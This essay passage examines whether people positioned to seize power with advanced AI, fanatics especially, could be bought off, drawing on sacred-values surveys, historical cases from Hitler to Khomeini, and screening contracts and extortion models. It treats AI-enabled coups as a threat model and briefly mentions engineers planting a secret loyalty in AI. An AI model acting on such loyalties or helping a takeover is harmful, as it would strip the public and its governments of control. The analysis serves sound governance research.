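One commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objects to its focus on ideology. The Mongols wanted an empire and didn't consider their enemies evil, the commenter argues, so a cure for fanaticism might prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. A co-author replies that fanatics are still the greater long-term danger, because "pure conquerors" have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever and would in principle be open to trade, compromise and changing their minds.

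Genghis Khan is a difficult example for both sides. A footnote in the paper cites evidence that he came to believe heaven had destined him to rule, and that he treated anyone who denied his right to world power as an enemy. The commenter thinks this matters less than the early Mongol Empire's religious tolerance, and seems right, at least about bargaining. The Mongols often spared cities that surrendered and paid tribute, and they usually let their subjects keep their religions. A ruler who wants obedience and taxes leaves room for much more of what other people value than one who also wants to control their beliefs.

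A conqueror who is open to compromise may still refuse a small share. The Mongols bargained over the terms of surrender, which is very different from accepting a small share and giving up the rest. A conqueror who always wants one more province has roughly linear preferences, and one who wants supremacy for its own sake may refuse any share, just as a fanatic might.

The commenter blames the worst conquests on imbalances of power and would rather make sure potential victims can fight back. The author answers that the values of the powerful matter most, since wars between states were relatively rare from about 1990 to 2015 even though the United States had an unusually large lead over its rivals. Both the balance of power and values matter for a buy-off offer. Making conquest riskier would lower the share a conqueror demands, but it would do much less to persuade someone who thinks bargaining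 is a sin.

### Believers who can bargain

The examples so far have been of extreme believers. Althaus and his co-authors stress that fanaticism is a matter of degree and that many fanatics can eventually change. They estimate very roughly that 500 million to 1 billion people hold fanatical views, but say the number depends heavily on where one draws the line. Most people with strong political or religious views are far from fanatical, and the same may be true of a power-holder with an ideology.

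A believer whose cause is limited to one territory, such as someone who wants his own people to live under religious law but doesn't mind how foreigners live, might be as easy to satisfy as an egoist. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that China's aims in Taiwan and Russia's in Ukraine may be "potentially satiable" because they concern historical claims to particular places, but they are not sure that either government would stop once it had what it wanted. Granting such claims would also sacrifice the people who live there, who may not want to belong to the believer's territory.

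Two groups can also want different places, like the easygoers and bodhisattvas in the auction described earlier. The bodhisattvas' goal grows with resources, but they could still leave the Milky Way to the easygoers because they wouldn't see one pleasant galaxy as a disaster.

Tomasik works through a compromise between two groups that seem completely opposed. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if it means eliminating most wild habitats. Both groups are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a human at all kinds of tasks, and the winner will impose its values. Each group has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

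The welfarists could offer to remove only 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They could keep some members of every species and add lifelike robots and simulated animals that don't suffer. If each side valued this outcome at about 60 percent of total victory, both would get 60 percent of that value for certain instead of an expected 50 percent. The deal works because each side can secure what matters most to it before giving up anything important.

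The same method could work if one side were stronger, but that side would need to be offered more. A believer with a 70 percent chance of taking over would accept only a package he thought at least 70 percent as good as victory. Tomasik accepts that such bargains favour the powerful, even if fairness requires otherwise.

An offer to a believer might therefore consist mainly of promises about how other people will behave. A power-holder who wanted to end animal suffering would refuse a fortune but might give up his AI systems in return for a worldwide ban on factory farming. Every such promise restricts other people's freedom, so this approach suits causes with a few important demands that others could live with. It would fail with someone who wanted to regulate culture in detail, down to individual songs and cartoons.

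Opposing campaigners compromise less than one would expect if compromise were so useful. Tomasik describes a 2008 proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities for and against gun control, or for and against abortion, should take the part of their spending that offsets the other side's and give it to a cause both support. Neither side would lose anything in its main struggle, and the shared cause would benefit. Tomasik hadn't heard of any organisation that did this. He suggests that each side may overestimate how effective its own spending is, that the two sides' work may not cancel exactly, or that donors may care more about showing which side they are on. All three would also make it harder to reach a settlement with a power-holder.

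Trust is another difficulty. Althaus and his co-authors argue that because people know a fanatic considers them evil, they find his threats easier to believe than his promises. Even bitter ideological enemies can make a deal. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union signed a pact in 1939 and cooperated for almost two years before Germany invaded. A government that bargained with a believer would have to check very carefully that he had handed over all his systems, since deceiving an enemy might count as a virtue in his doctrine.

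### Waiting for believers to change their minds

A believer who refuses a share today might accept one after living longer and learning more. Doctrines also change under pressure. The Mormon Church had endorsed polygamy, but its president announced a revelation against it in 1890, after the United States government pressed the church to stop. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. But the church had a living authority who could revise its teaching, and a movement based on a closed set of texts may not.

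The essay *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* defends a related kind of optimism. CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", is roughly what a person would want after learning more and reflecting for a long time. The essay objects to the view that being a dictator makes someone so bad at reflection that his eventual values would be worse than those a random animal or a current chatbot would reach through the same process. A dictator could meet this low standard and still want to impose a doctrine on everyone.

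Reflection can also help only people who are willing to let it change them. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus thinks it plausible that some fanatics will regard giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil, and will use AI to make the world match those beliefs instead. For such a person, a settlement offering a thousand years of life in an open society would carry the extra risk of losing his faith. He might demand AI advisers that would never question it. The government could easily grant this for him alone, but it would then lose its best hope that he would later become more tolerant.

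### Strong convictions without fanaticism

Refusing to sell a cause is not a sign of fanaticism. Martin Luther King Jr. would presumably have turned down any fortune to abandon the civil rights movement, and most people admire him for that kind of integrity. Althaus and his co-authors use him as their example of strong moral conviction without fanaticism. His views were radical for his time, but he was open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence.

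King's demands also left his opponents a great deal. Under equal voting rights, white voters would lose their monopoly on power but keep their votes, their churches and their right to argue against him. A government could settle with such a movement by granting the reforms it asked for, without needing to give its leader a private reward. The leader would not try to take over the state, so he would not be a power-holder in the sense used here.

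A person can become more dangerous without becoming more certain of his cause. Someone with King's goals who controlled an AI-run army and was willing to use it might do great harm in the name of equality. Before deciding what to offer a power-holder with a cause, a government would need to know whether he rejects violence, whether he accepts that he could be wrong, and how much freedom everyone else would have if he won.

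## Evidence from offers made to people with ideological goals

A believer who turns down a fortune might be uninterested in it, or the offer might insult him and make him harder to deal with than if nobody had mentioned money. Most of the evidence for the second reaction comes from surveys in the West Bank and Gaza, in which researchers asked residents how they felt about possible peace deals.

### Paying Israelis and Palestinians to compromise

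Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, questioned 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in the deals, but only some, whom the researchers called "moral absolutists", said they would refuse them whatever they were offered in return. Among the settlers, 46 percent said Jews may never give up any of the Land of Israel. Over four-fifths of the refugees felt the same way about the right of return, the claim to return to the homes Palestinians lost when Israel was founded. Among the students, 54 percent treated both this right and Jerusalem as sacred.

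The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a deal. The first was only a compromise in return for peace. The second added a benefit, usually money. The third left out the benefit, but the other side also gave up something it held sacred. Each group responded to two sets of deals, one of which appears below.

| Group | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
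| Settlers | Israel leaves 99% of the West Bank, and a Palestinian state is created | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians renounce the right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians renounce the right of return and get a state | The United States and the European Union pay that state $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel renounces its sacred claim to the West Bank |
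| Students | Palestinians recognise a sacred Jewish right to Israel and get a state | Israel pays that state $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for past wrongs |

Participants then reported their anger and disgust, and estimated how many of their own people would support violence against the deal. The refugees also reported how much joy they felt on hearing of a suicide attack.

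The added benefit made participants who were not absolutists less hostile, as bargaining theory predicts, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. In two of the deals, the benefit was a life free of war or attack instead of money, and the settlers who read one of these reacted the same way.

Symbolic concessions made the absolutists less hostile. They roughly halved the odds that students would feel intense anger and the odds that refugees would feel joy at a suicide attack. The odds that settlers would strongly support violence fell by three-quarters. If 20 percent of a group would otherwise have given such an extreme answer, halving the odds would lower that to about 11 percent, and cutting them by three-quarters, to about 6 percent. The concessions did not make participants more confident that the deal would be carried out, so they probably did not reduce hostility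 by making peace seem more likely.

Ginges and colleagues report averages and significance tests for the effect of money but no comparable odds, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect much more clearly than its size. Each version of the deal also reached only about 90 absolutist settlers. Random assignment makes it fairly safe to say that the benefit caused the extra hostility among absolutists, but it can't show that holding a sacred value made them react differently from everyone else, since they may also have been more religious or more distrustful of the other side.

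The sums were small compared with a buy-off offer. A billion dollars a year was less than 1 percent of Israel's national income at the time. But some evidence suggests that larger sums would offend more. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) describe asking families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. Respondents found 10,000 dinars more acceptable than 100,000, and a million much less acceptable than either. A modest payment could make up for a lost wage or a demolished house, whereas a large one implied that the bomber had died for money. If a project head with ideological goals reasoned this way, raising the offer from one galaxy to ten would make it more offensive.

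### Repeating the experiment in Iran

Researchers have found similar reactions to deals over Iran's nuclear programme, which became a matter of national pride much more recently than Jerusalem did. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) reports a pilot with 75 Iranians, only eight of whom said that Iran should not give up the programme however great the benefits. These eight predicted much more public anger at a deal that included $40 billion than at the same deal without it. The difference was more than four standard deviations, which is implausibly large for almost any psychological effect and suggests that a sample of eight is too small to be reliable.

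In a later, larger study, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) asked 1,418 Iranians about giving up nuclear energy and another 579 about giving up nuclear weapons. In the basic deal, Israel would give up its own programme too. Some participants read that Iran would also receive $40 billion, and others that it would face new sanctions if it refused. Fourteen percent of those asked about nuclear energy, or 193 people, held it sacred. Both the reward and the threat lowered these people's approval of the deal and raised the anger they predicted among other Iranians.

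If about a third of participants read each version, the reported statistics imply that approval fell by about 0.3 standard deviations and anger rose by about 0.4. These effects are modest, and the one on approval only just passes a lenient test of significance. The researchers found no significant difference between the reward and the threat and combined them in their analysis, so the study gives no separate estimate of the harm done by money.

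Neither reward nor threat had a detectable effect on people who held nuclear weapons sacred, but there were only 75 of them, and the difference between the energy and weapons results was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that Iranians would respond differently to offers about weapons than to offers about energy. The $40 billion also did not move participants who held neither programme sacred, whereas material benefits had softened non-absolutists in the earlier experiment.

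Atran, Ginges and Medin worked on all three of these experiments, and no independent team appears to have repeated the original one with similar participants. Independent work supports the idea that people value disputed land for more than its material worth. *Contested Ground* (Manekin, Grossman and Mitts, 2018) used survey experiments in Israel and found that many Jewish voters, including centrists, were attached to the West Bank for intangible reasons. It did not test whether offering them money made them more hostile.

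Money can also put people off when nothing sacred is involved. In an experiment reported in *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*, 39 percent of people ate a cookie that a stranger offered them, but only 21 percent ate it when the stranger also offered to pay them $2. They seem to have suspected a catch. An Israeli settler might likewise wonder why anyone would pay a billion dollars a year for a deal supposedly good for both sides. Dehghani and colleagues partly ruled this out by asking participants whether the deal was meant to mislead Iranians, and controlling for their answers did not change the results. Suspicion also doesn't explain why the extra benefit softened the other Israelis and Palestinians, unless only the absolutists were suspicious.

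People may sound more principled in surveys than they are, because they give up nothing by refusing a hypothetical offer. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) offered 43 adults up to $100 in real money to sign statements contradicting their own values, which ranged from preferring Pepsi to believing in God. On average, participants named a price for 59 percent of their answers. For every statement, more people were willing to sell their signature than had said they would change the belief or behaviour for money, perhaps because signing a piece of paper is a much smaller act. Few people would sell answers about the sanctity of human life, even though doing so would have harmed nobody.

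Sacred values also don't rule out agreement between whole populations. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (2025) used representative samples to compare 256 possible Israeli–Palestinian deals with the status quo. Both publics preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular of these combined practical benefits, such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, with recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. But a population can favour such a deal on average while its absolutists are prepared to fight it, so a government bargaining with one power-holder can't infer from the average that this person would accept.

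### Leaders and symbolic concessions

These participants were ordinary people answering hypothetical questions. They had no power to sign a treaty, and the money would mostly have gone to their country. A power-holder would be considering a private fortune in return for power he already had. He might be more used to trading one aim for another, or he might have risen through his movement by never doing so. Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, acknowledges that his theory of "devoted actors", people who will make extreme sacrifices for a group and its sacred values, does not directly model leaders' decisions.

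Atran and Axelrod put similar proposals to Israeli and Palestinian leaders in early 2007. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, refused to give up the right of return in exchange for peace. When they added American aid, he refused more forcefully, saying "we do not sell ourselves for any amount". He thought an Israeli apology would be important, but only as a beginning, because Palestinians had also lost houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, was willing to consider a Palestinian state if Hamas and the other factions recognised the Jewish people's right to one. But he also wanted new Palestinian textbooks and a border that kept Israel's main airport out of missile range.

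The leaders therefore required symbolic concessions before serious talks, with material demands to follow. These interviews are weaker evidence than the experiments because each leader heard all the versions, and the contrast may have led some to make a show of indignation. Politicians who expect to be quoted also have a strong reason to sound incorruptible.

West Germany's payments to Israel are a better test, because both governments had to act. Israel badly needed money in 1951 but would not discuss compensation until Germany publicly acknowledged what it had done to the Jews. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer did so in parliament that September. Atran and Axelrod call the speech half-hearted, since he also claimed that most Germans had abhorred the crimes, but it was enough for talks to begin. Many Israelis still regarded German compensation as blood money. Protesters stoned the Israeli parliament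 in January 1952 while it debated whether to negotiate, and the government won the vote by only 61 to 50. Later that year, Germany agreed to provide goods and services worth three billion marks.

Israel accepted the money as partial repayment for stolen property and never offered forgiveness in return, so it was not selling anything sacred. Hamas leaders made a similar distinction when they told Atran that compensation for refugees might be acceptable alongside a sincere apology and the return of a small number of them. A sum that would be insulting as payment for giving up a claim can be acceptable as compensation for a wrong. A government dealing with a believer might therefore have more success compensating people his movement regards as victims than offering him a fortune, provided that those people really had been wronged.

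An apology can also fail. In 2000 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, seemed to express regret for past American conduct towards Iran, but her government complained that unelected officials controlled the country's army, courts and police. A former Iranian diplomat told Atran and Axelrod that Iran's leaders took the complaint as a call for a coup. Some gestures are also harder to make than outsiders realise. Letting Muslim girls wear headscarves in French state schools would seem trivial to most Americans, but many French people think it would violate a founding principle of the republic.

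Vague language can make a concession easier. Atran and Axelrod suggest that Palestinians might accept a capital in "Jerusalem" made up of the city's Arab suburbs and part of the Temple Mount, without feeling less attached to the city as a whole. They also propose that each side begin by renouncing claims its own leaders privately know to be false, such as the Hamas charter's endorsement of a forged antisemitic tract. A mediator in Northern Ireland told them this step took nine years there, which is longer than a government would have if it faced someone who could seize power within months.

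### Gaza's settlers and the limits of stated anger

Israel's 2005 withdrawal from Gaza allows a rough comparison between what people said they would do and what they did. Shortly before the withdrawal, researchers asked settlers about the compensation the government was offering them. According to Atran, these real offers made the settlers more ready to use violence against their own government.

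That August, the army and police cleared about 8,000 settlers from Gaza in roughly a week. Many had left before the deadline. Others barricaded themselves in synagogues or fought with the police, but killed no soldiers or police. Two Jewish extremists who opposed the withdrawal murdered eight Arabs elsewhere that month, but the great majority of opponents gave way once tens of thousands of troops arrived.

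An American official told Atran and Axelrod that Prime Minister Ariel Sharon later regretted scolding the settlers for wasting money and endangering soldiers, and wished he had called them Zionist heroes making one more sacrifice. Such praise might have reduced their bitterness, but troops would probably still have been needed to remove them.

### Britain's approaches to Hitler

The British government twice explored giving Hitler something valuable in return for peace in Europe. On 3 March 1938 its ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, suggested that Germany might take part in a new system for governing a large area of central Africa. Germany would administer a territory of its own under rules on trade, demilitarisation and the treatment of the African inhabitants, who had no say in the scheme. In return, Britain wanted limits on bombers and German help in keeping the peace, especially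 over Austria and Czechoslovakia.

This was a serious idea but not yet a firm offer. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain had discussed it with senior ministers, but there was no settled map, and much of the land belonged to Belgium and Portugal, neither of which had agreed. Hitler replied that colonies could wait for as long as ten years. He asked why Britain didn't simply give back the ones Germany had lost after the First World War, and he rejected any interference in central Europe. He promised a written answer but never sent one. German troops entered Austria nine days after the meeting.

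The loan discussed in July 1939 was a much less firm offer. Robert Hudson, a junior trade minister, met Helmuth Wohlthat, an economic official who worked for Hermann Göring and had come to London for a whaling conference. Hudson talked about developing colonies and markets jointly, and about helping Germany financially if it disarmed. Newspapers soon reported a loan of up to £1 billion. Chamberlain told parliament that Hudson had expressed only personal views and that the government was not proposing a loan. Wohlthat also met Chamberlain's closest adviser, Horace Wilson, but British and German records disagree about how much Wilson suggested.

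Hitler therefore never rejected a billion pounds that Britain was ready to pay, and it is unclear whether he ever saw the idea as an offer. He had already told his generals in May that the quarrel with Poland was really about living space in the east. He showed no sign in either case of being insulted by the payment, so these approaches are poor evidence for the backfire found in the surveys. They suggest instead that Britain was offering the wrong things. Hitler did accept deals that advanced his own programme, including the Munich agreement of September 1938, which gave him the Czech borderlands, and the pact with Stalin, which gave him western Poland, but he later broke both.

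Atran and Axelrod also say that Hitler turned down huge payments to reclassify a small number of Austrian Jews. But the regime accepted payment in the best-known case of this kind. The Wittgensteins, a rich Viennese family, handed over much of their foreign fortune, including a large quantity of gold, and in 1939 the authorities reclassified them as only partly Jewish. This allowed two elderly sisters to stay in Vienna through the war, but the racial laws did not change for anyone else. So even with a very dangerous believer, money may save particular people without changing the doctrine's main demands.

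Britain's War Cabinet decided in late May 1940 not to negotiate with Germany, when officers expected to rescue only 30,000 to 50,000 troops from Dunkirk. Atran attributes this largely to devotion to the nation and its values, but he concedes that Britain may also have refused because it couldn't trust Hitler to keep a bargain. Hitler had occupied Prague less than six months after promising at Munich to respect a settlement. A refusal alone can't show whether someone holds a value sacred or merely distrusts the person making the offer, and in Britain's case both were probably true.

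### Khomeini and the ceasefire of 1988

Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, founder of the Islamic Republic of Iran, is a clearer case of a believer who refused to settle and later did. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, but by mid-1982 Iran had recovered most of its territory and Iraq wanted peace. Arab governments reportedly offered Iran tens of billions of dollars in reparations, though accounts differ on the amount and whether the offer was firm. Khomeini invaded Iraq instead. He wanted Saddam Hussein removed from power and presented the war as a struggle between Islam and unbelief.

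In July 1987 the United Nations Security Council called for a ceasefire in Resolution 598. Iran took almost a year to accept, and by then its position was desperate. Iraq had fired missiles at Tehran, used chemical weapons on a large scale and retaken the Faw peninsula in April 1988. The US Navy sank or crippled several Iranian ships the same month. On 3 July an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, and some Iranian leaders took this as a sign that the United States was entering the war. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards told Khomeini that Iran could expect no victories for five years and would need thousands of new tanks and artillery pieces to win.

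Iran accepted the resolution in mid-July, and Khomeini compared the decision to drinking poison. He had received no fortune and no personal guarantee. The resolution did contain a symbolic concession, a request that the UN secretary-general look into setting up an impartial inquiry into who had started the war. Iran had long demanded that the world name Iraq as the aggressor. But the clause had been there from the beginning, so it can't explain why Iran accepted in 1988 and not in 1987. Once defeats had made acceptance necessary, the clause may have made it a little easier to defend.

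Khomeini also had unusual freedom to change course. He had founded the revolution, so rivals could not easily accuse him of betraying it. In January 1988 he had ruled that the interests of the Islamic state could override even prayer, fasting and pilgrimage.

The ceasefire did not mean he had become more moderate. That summer his government executed thousands of political prisoners, and the following February he called for the death of the novelist Salman Rushdie. He gave up the war but kept his office and the religious state he had built, which he would have had to give up in a buy-off. The ceasefire therefore shows that a believer may drop one sacred aim to save a more important one, but it is little evidence of whether he would have sold both.

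Iran's nuclear agreement of 2015 followed a similar pattern. Khomeini's successor, Ali Khamenei, allowed negotiators to accept deep cuts in enriched uranium and in the centrifuges that produce it, in return for sanctions relief. Iran kept the right it had insisted on most, to enrich uranium on its own soil, even though the agreement looks like a material bargain over something many of Khamenei's supporters held sacred. The deals in the 2010 survey, by contrast, would have ended the programme. Sanctions probably led Iran to negotiate, and letting it keep some enrichment made an agreement possible. The United States withdrew in 2018, which gave Iran's leaders a practical reason to distrust the next offer.

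### When pressure produces a settlement

In most of these cases, believers settled more because of force or exhaustion than because of generosity. Symbolic concessions seem to have mattered mainly in determining how much they had to give up and whether they could bear to admit it. Japan's surrender in 1945 involved both force and a symbolic concession. American advisers argued that the Japanese would fight to the death if the Allies threatened their emperor, and the United States eventually let him keep his throne while still calling the surrender unconditional. Atran and Axelrod treat this as a successful reframing of a sacred value, and it probably saved lives, but it came after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and the Soviet Union had entered the war.

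The survey of Iranians found that threats can cause the same anger as bribes, so pressure may harden a movement for years before it works. Iran kept fighting for six years after it could have had peace, and hundreds of thousands of people on both sides died. The type of loss may matter too. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, a study of Israeli attitudes, found that a warning that continued conflict threatened the country's democracy could shift the views of non-religious Israelis, who cared about democracy for its own sake. A believer might likewise listen to evidence that a failed coup would destroy his movement, even if he ignored the danger to himself.

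A government can't count on exhaustion to make a believer compromise if he is winning. Khomeini gave way when his generals could no longer promise him victory, whereas Hitler in March 1938 expected to be stronger every year and could ignore an offer of land in Africa. A believer with the project head's lead in AI would be in a position more like Hitler's. The government could still make symbolic concessions that take little from other people, such as acknowledging a real injustice to his community, but it would probably have to lower his chance of success as well.

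## Mixed motives, false claims and rewards for threatening

Many rulers have no strong doctrine but want more than comfort. Saleh, who went back to war despite his fortune and immunity, seems to have been one of them. Someone like him is selfish, but owning a galaxy wouldn't get him what he wants.

### Rulers who want comfort and rulers who want obedience

*The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (Wintrobe 1990) models two extreme kinds of dictator. The tinpot wants palaces, Mercedes-Benzes and Swiss bank accounts, and seeks only as much power as he needs to stay in office and enjoy them. The totalitarian wants as much power as he can get. In Wintrobe's later book, according to The Independent Review (1999), every dictator cares about a weighted average of power and personal consumption, and these two types are the ends of the scale. Wintrobe's definition of a totalitarian doesn't require a doctrine,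 so such a dictator might want power for a cause or simply because he enjoys it.

How much a plotter values power can matter more to a buy-off than the size of the fortune offered. No fortune is large enough to buy off a plotter who cares too much about commanding other people.

Rich people today can buy some obedience because their employees need the wages. If everyone had a comfortable income, few people would put up with a domineering employer, so a fortune would buy less deference than it does now, even if it bought more houses. If a rich person who wants deference were satisfied with getting it from machines, the world could supply it at little expense, as long as the machines couldn't suffer. But if he values deference only from people who have no choice, he wants to take away their freedom, and no payment can substitute for that.

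Former presidents give some evidence of this attachment. Ian Khama, who led Botswana until 2018, mentioned "all the attention you get" alongside the benefits when the Mail & Guardian asked him about being head of state. In Kenya, Uhuru Kenyatta kept defending his party after leaving the presidency, even though the law restricts former presidents' political activity. He risked losing his retirement package, according to Business Daily Africa. Kenyatta could afford to lose a pension because his family is one of the richest in the country. His choice shows that he wasn't after the money, but it doesn't show how much money would have changed his mind.

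### Why a plotter might lie about her motives

A government can't observe how much a plotter cares about comfort, power or a cause, and the plotter may gain by misleading it. One galaxy is just enough to buy off the head of the AI project, but a believer who valued every region equally would want 70 percent of everything. If she could convince the government that she was such a believer, it might offer her far more. Professing a faith is easy. Saddam Hussein, who led a largely secular party, added the words "God is great" to Iraq's flag shortly before the Gulf War of 1991, and historians still disagree about how sincere his turn to religion was.

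Pretending to be a fanatic is risky because the government may stop negotiating and strengthen its defences. Suppose this would cut a plotter's chance of a successful coup from 70 to 50 percent, while a successful bluff would win her a share large enough to give her almost everything she wanted. If the government has offered her one galaxy, bluffing is worthwhile when it has more than a 43 percent chance of working, but if the offer is ten galaxies, the bluff needs a 92 percent chance. An opening offer that is slightly too generous therefore removes most of a satiable person's reason to lie.

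A fanatic has the opposite reason to lie. He can claim to want a quiet life, take the share and use it to try again. Lenin accepted very harsh peace terms from Germany in March 1918 and told his party that the revolution needed a breathing space. His government renounced the treaty that November, two days after Germany's armistice with the Western Allies, and sent the Red Army west. A fanatic negotiating a buy-off would presumably hide such plans.

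A ruler's past behaviour is harder to fake than a speech. In Wintrobe's model, dictators stay in power through a mixture of loyalty and repression. When the economy slumps, loyalty falls, and a "tinpot" dictator represses people more to keep the modest amount of power he needs. He eases off when the economy recovers. A totalitarian does the opposite, because he uses the extra loyalty that comes with growth to tighten his control. A ruler who cracked down when he was already popular and secure therefore probably wants more than luxuries. Since growth makes the totalitarian in the model more repressive, abundance may not soften every ruler.

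The test can mislead. According to Times Higher Education's *Purge to succeed*, Wintrobe regards the Shah of Iran as a tinpot who mistakenly relaxed repression as the economy got worse. An observer applying the test at the time would have taken him for a totalitarian. *The economics of dictatorship* points out that rulers can also move from one type to another. And the project head has never been a ruler, so a government would have to judge her by how she ran a company.

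### A choice between two contracts

The government could instead offer a plotter two contracts and learn something about his motives from his choice. The wealth contract gives ten galaxies but forbids weapons, powerful AI systems and public office. The office contract gives one galaxy and a limited post, such as governing a province under national law.

Suppose a comfort-seeker, a power-lover and a believer each have an even chance of taking over, and each values a successful coup at 1. The comfort-seeker gets 95 percent of that value from private wants, which are satiable as described earlier, and 5 percent from power over others. The power-lover gets 40 percent from the same private wants and 60 percent from power. Governing a province would give either of them half the satisfaction of absolute rule. The believer cares only about imposing his doctrine everywhere, so he values a contract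 only for the chance it gives him to try again. That chance is 5 percent if the contract gives him wealth and 20 percent if it gives him office.

| Plotter | Attempting a coup | Wealth contract | Office contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort-seeker | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Power-lover | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Believer | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

People who want comfort take the wealth, those who want power take the office, and those motivated by their beliefs refuse both. At these odds, the government learns what each person wants from their choice, without relying on what they say.

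The test can fail at other odds. If the power-lover had a 70 percent chance of success, he would refuse both contracts too, and the government couldn't tell him from the believer. To win him over, the office would have to give him more than two-thirds of the satisfaction of absolute rule, which would probably make the office dangerous. A believer with only a 10 percent chance today would accept the office because it would double his chance of winning later, so he would look just like a power-lover. A weak believer may therefore be easier to sign up than a strong one and still be a bad choice.

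Distrust can also make the results misleading. If the comfort-seeker thought the wealth contract had a 60 percent chance of lasting and the office contract a 90 percent chance, she would value them at 0.55 and 0.63. She would then choose the office for protection, as Pinochet may have done when he kept command of the army. She would also choose it if a governor could steal another nine galaxies, so the office must not offer a way to get rich.

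The government can make the wealth contract less useful to a believer by paying in homes, medical care and entertainment that the recipient can't sell or give away. This restriction takes very little from a comfort-seeker and makes a second coup much harder to finance. Better drafting may not solve the problem with the office contract, which is that the people of the province would get a governor chosen for his ability to threaten the country.

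### How payments create challengers

If the world pays people who could seize power, then being able to seize power becomes more valuable. Let N be the number of people who could acquire this ability, and suppose that the cost of doing so is spread evenly among them from zero up to C. Let v be what an attempted coup is worth to each of them and b what the payment is worth. People acquire the ability if it costs less than it brings, so the number of challengers is

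without an offer: N·v/C

with an offer: N·b/C

Nobody accepts a payment worth less to them than an attempt, so the value of the payment, b, is at least as large as the value of an attempt, v, and the number of challengers can't fall. For satiable people with a 70 percent chance of success, v is 0.70 and a payment of ten galaxies is worth 0.96. If there would have been 100 challengers without the offer, there are 137 with it.

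Paying could still make attempted coups much rarer. If one negotiation in ten broke down and led to a coup attempt, there would be about 134 challengers but only 13 attempts, compared with 100 if nobody paid. The more serious danger comes from people who would never stage a coup but would build the means to stage one in order to be paid. If there were twenty such people for every willing plotter, with the same range of costs, the prospect of ten galaxies would attract about 2,700 of them. Some would change their minds, and others would lose their systems to thieves or ambitious deputies. If 4 percent of these cases led to an attempted coup, there would be about 110 attempts, more than if nobody paid.

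The risk that payments will encourage new threats depends heavily on how many people would expect a payment and could act on that expectation. There are few possible challengers if only three or four organisations in the world can build the strongest AI, but many if thousands of engineers could plant a secret loyalty in it.

England's payments to Viking fleets are the classic warning that paying off a threat can invite more. King Æthelred's government paid £10,000 in 991, £16,000 in 994, £24,000 in 1002 and £48,000 in 1012, and the Danish prince Cnut conquered the country in 1016. The rising sums fit the idea that payment attracted raiders, but England was rich and badly defended and might have attracted them anyway. One of the leaders paid in 994, the future Norwegian king Olaf Tryggvason, promised never to attack England again and kept his word. Paying him seems to have worked, though it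 did not stop other raiders.

*The Golden Hello and Political Transitions* (Aidt, Albornoz and Gassebner, 2017) provides more systematic evidence from countries that could expect new loans from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank right after a change of regime. The prospect of these loans made autocracies more likely to become democracies, but also made democracies less likely to survive. If this reflects incentives, as the paper's model suggests, money that arrives after a change of government can reward people for overthrowing a good government as well as for replacing a bad one. The loans went to governments, not private individuals, so a personal fortune might have a stronger or weaker effect.

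### Extortion

An extortionist threatens to do something he has no other reason to do, whereas a coup would benefit the project head even if nobody offered to pay her to call it off. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their Forethought essay, imagine that Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether he hands them over or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In an ordinary trade, both sides can end up better off than if they had never met.

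A buy-off can lead to extortion if the recipient uses her share to make new threats. Suppose she holds one billionth of everything, about four galaxies, and threatens to fill it with suffering. If the rest of the world considers each galaxy of suffering 1,000 times as bad as losing a galaxy of its own, it might give her up to a millionth of everything, or 4,000 galaxies, to stop her. That is a thousand times her original share. This risk is another reason for the ban on torture and the inspections discussed earlier, which would have to begin before she received the share.

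MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. If some threats were carried out, the damage could, on many moral views, outweigh the gains from trade, because some terrible things may take far fewer resources to create than equally good ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they have not studied the problem closely and that little has been published on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

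One possible rule is to pay people only for giving up things they would have done anyway, and never for dropping a threat. Applying this rule would require knowing what the project head would do if nobody could pay her, and an extortionist would claim that she had always planned to act.

### The Ibrahim Prize

Defenders of payment can reply that it need not reward threats, because it could go to people who reach high office lawfully and leave on time. The best-known attempt at this is the Ibrahim Prize for former African heads of state and government, which the Sudanese-born mobile phone billionaire Mo Ibrahim launched in 2006. The winner receives $5 million over ten years and then $200,000 a year for life. According to The Irish Times' *Corrupt African leaders offered 'go straight' carrot*, the original terms also provided $200,000 a year for good causes of the winner's choice. Ibrahim reasoned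 that Western leaders can find well-paid work after politics, whereas "our guys have no life after office".

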